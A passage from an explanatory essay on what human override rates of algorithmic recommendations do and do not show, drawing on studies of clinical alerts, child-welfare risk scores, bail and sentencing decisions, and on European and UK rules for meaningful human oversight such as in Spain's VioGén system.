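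Doctors overrode both types of alert at nearly the same rate, 77 per cent for allergies and 78 per cent for kidney function. But they were mostly right to ignore the allergy alert, which was badly designed, and mostly wrong to ignore the kidney alert, which was useful. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would miss this difference. Doctors who learn to dismiss the allergy alert may also carry that habit over to the kidney alert.

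Whether an override was appropriate is a reviewer's opinion, formed with more time than the doctor had. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) also looked at what happened to patients in intensive care. They judged about 82 per cent of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 16 in every 100 inappropriate overrides and about 3 in every 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers' judgments were therefore related to harm, although sicker patients may both set off more alerts and suffer more harm.

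These studies are out of date as a description of hospital software, since the alerts came from fixed rules and the first study's data are more than a decade old, but their method still applies. A reviewer can sample both accepted and rejected recommendations, judge each without seeing what the doctor did, and estimate how often doctors accept bad recommendations and reject good ones.

### When the score itself was wrong

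In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, helped by an algorithm that scores each report for risk. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, which created an accidental experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the correct scores would have been and compared how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores.

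Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have used information other than the score, such as the caller's account or the family's history. This is good evidence that workers in a real job can distinguish correct scores from wrong ones.

The errors came from a fault, though, and may have been easier to notice than the mistakes the algorithm makes when it works as intended. A score that doesn't reflect a family's record will look odd to someone who has the record open. De-Arteaga and colleagues also counted a score as an error if it differed from the one the algorithm should have shown, whether or not it predicted correctly what would happen to the child.

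*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked. An override rate for the whole court would combine both groups, and a rule against overriding would also stop the skilled judges.

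A researcher who calls an override a mistake must also know what the person was trying to achieve. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that sentencing judges in Virginia often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. The scores were high because youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people also think youth makes an offender less to blame. If a judge shows leniency for that reason, a later offence doesn't prove she misread the risk.

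Even when outcomes are known, it is hard to tell what the advice contributed. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that in studies of real courts and prisons, it is hard to separate the effect of a risk tool from other changes that happen at the same time. They ran a controlled experiment instead, and also interviewed professionals who use such a tool. The professionals did not want a fully automated system, but valued the tool for training, consistency and checking their predictions in difficult cases.

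### What regulators ask for

Agreement rates can matter legally. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output, so regulators have had to decide when a person's involvement is enough to take a decision outside the rule.

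Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight of a decision must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote "meaningful human involvement" into law.

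The UK's Information Commissioner's Office comes closest to giving agreement rates a role in judging human review. In its guidance on AI and data protection, it warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. High agreement is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of that assessment. The guidance sets no percentage above which human involvement stops being meaningful, which is sensible because 97 per cent might be too high for one system and too low for another.

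Eticas similarly argues that VioGén should face independent audits because officers almost always accept its scores. Spanish law requires oversight, including audits, of fully automated administrative acts, but the rule doesn't cover VioGén because an officer is involved. The case for an audit is strong, but it would be just as strong if officers changed a third of the scores, because nobody outside the ministry could tell whether those changes protected women or endangered them.

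The European guidelines don't apply directly to VioGén because a separate law covers police data in Spain. By the guidelines' standard, an officer using VioGén-2 has the authority to change a decision in only one direction. The officer can give a woman more protection than the system recommends, but must record the system's risk level even when convinced it is too high.
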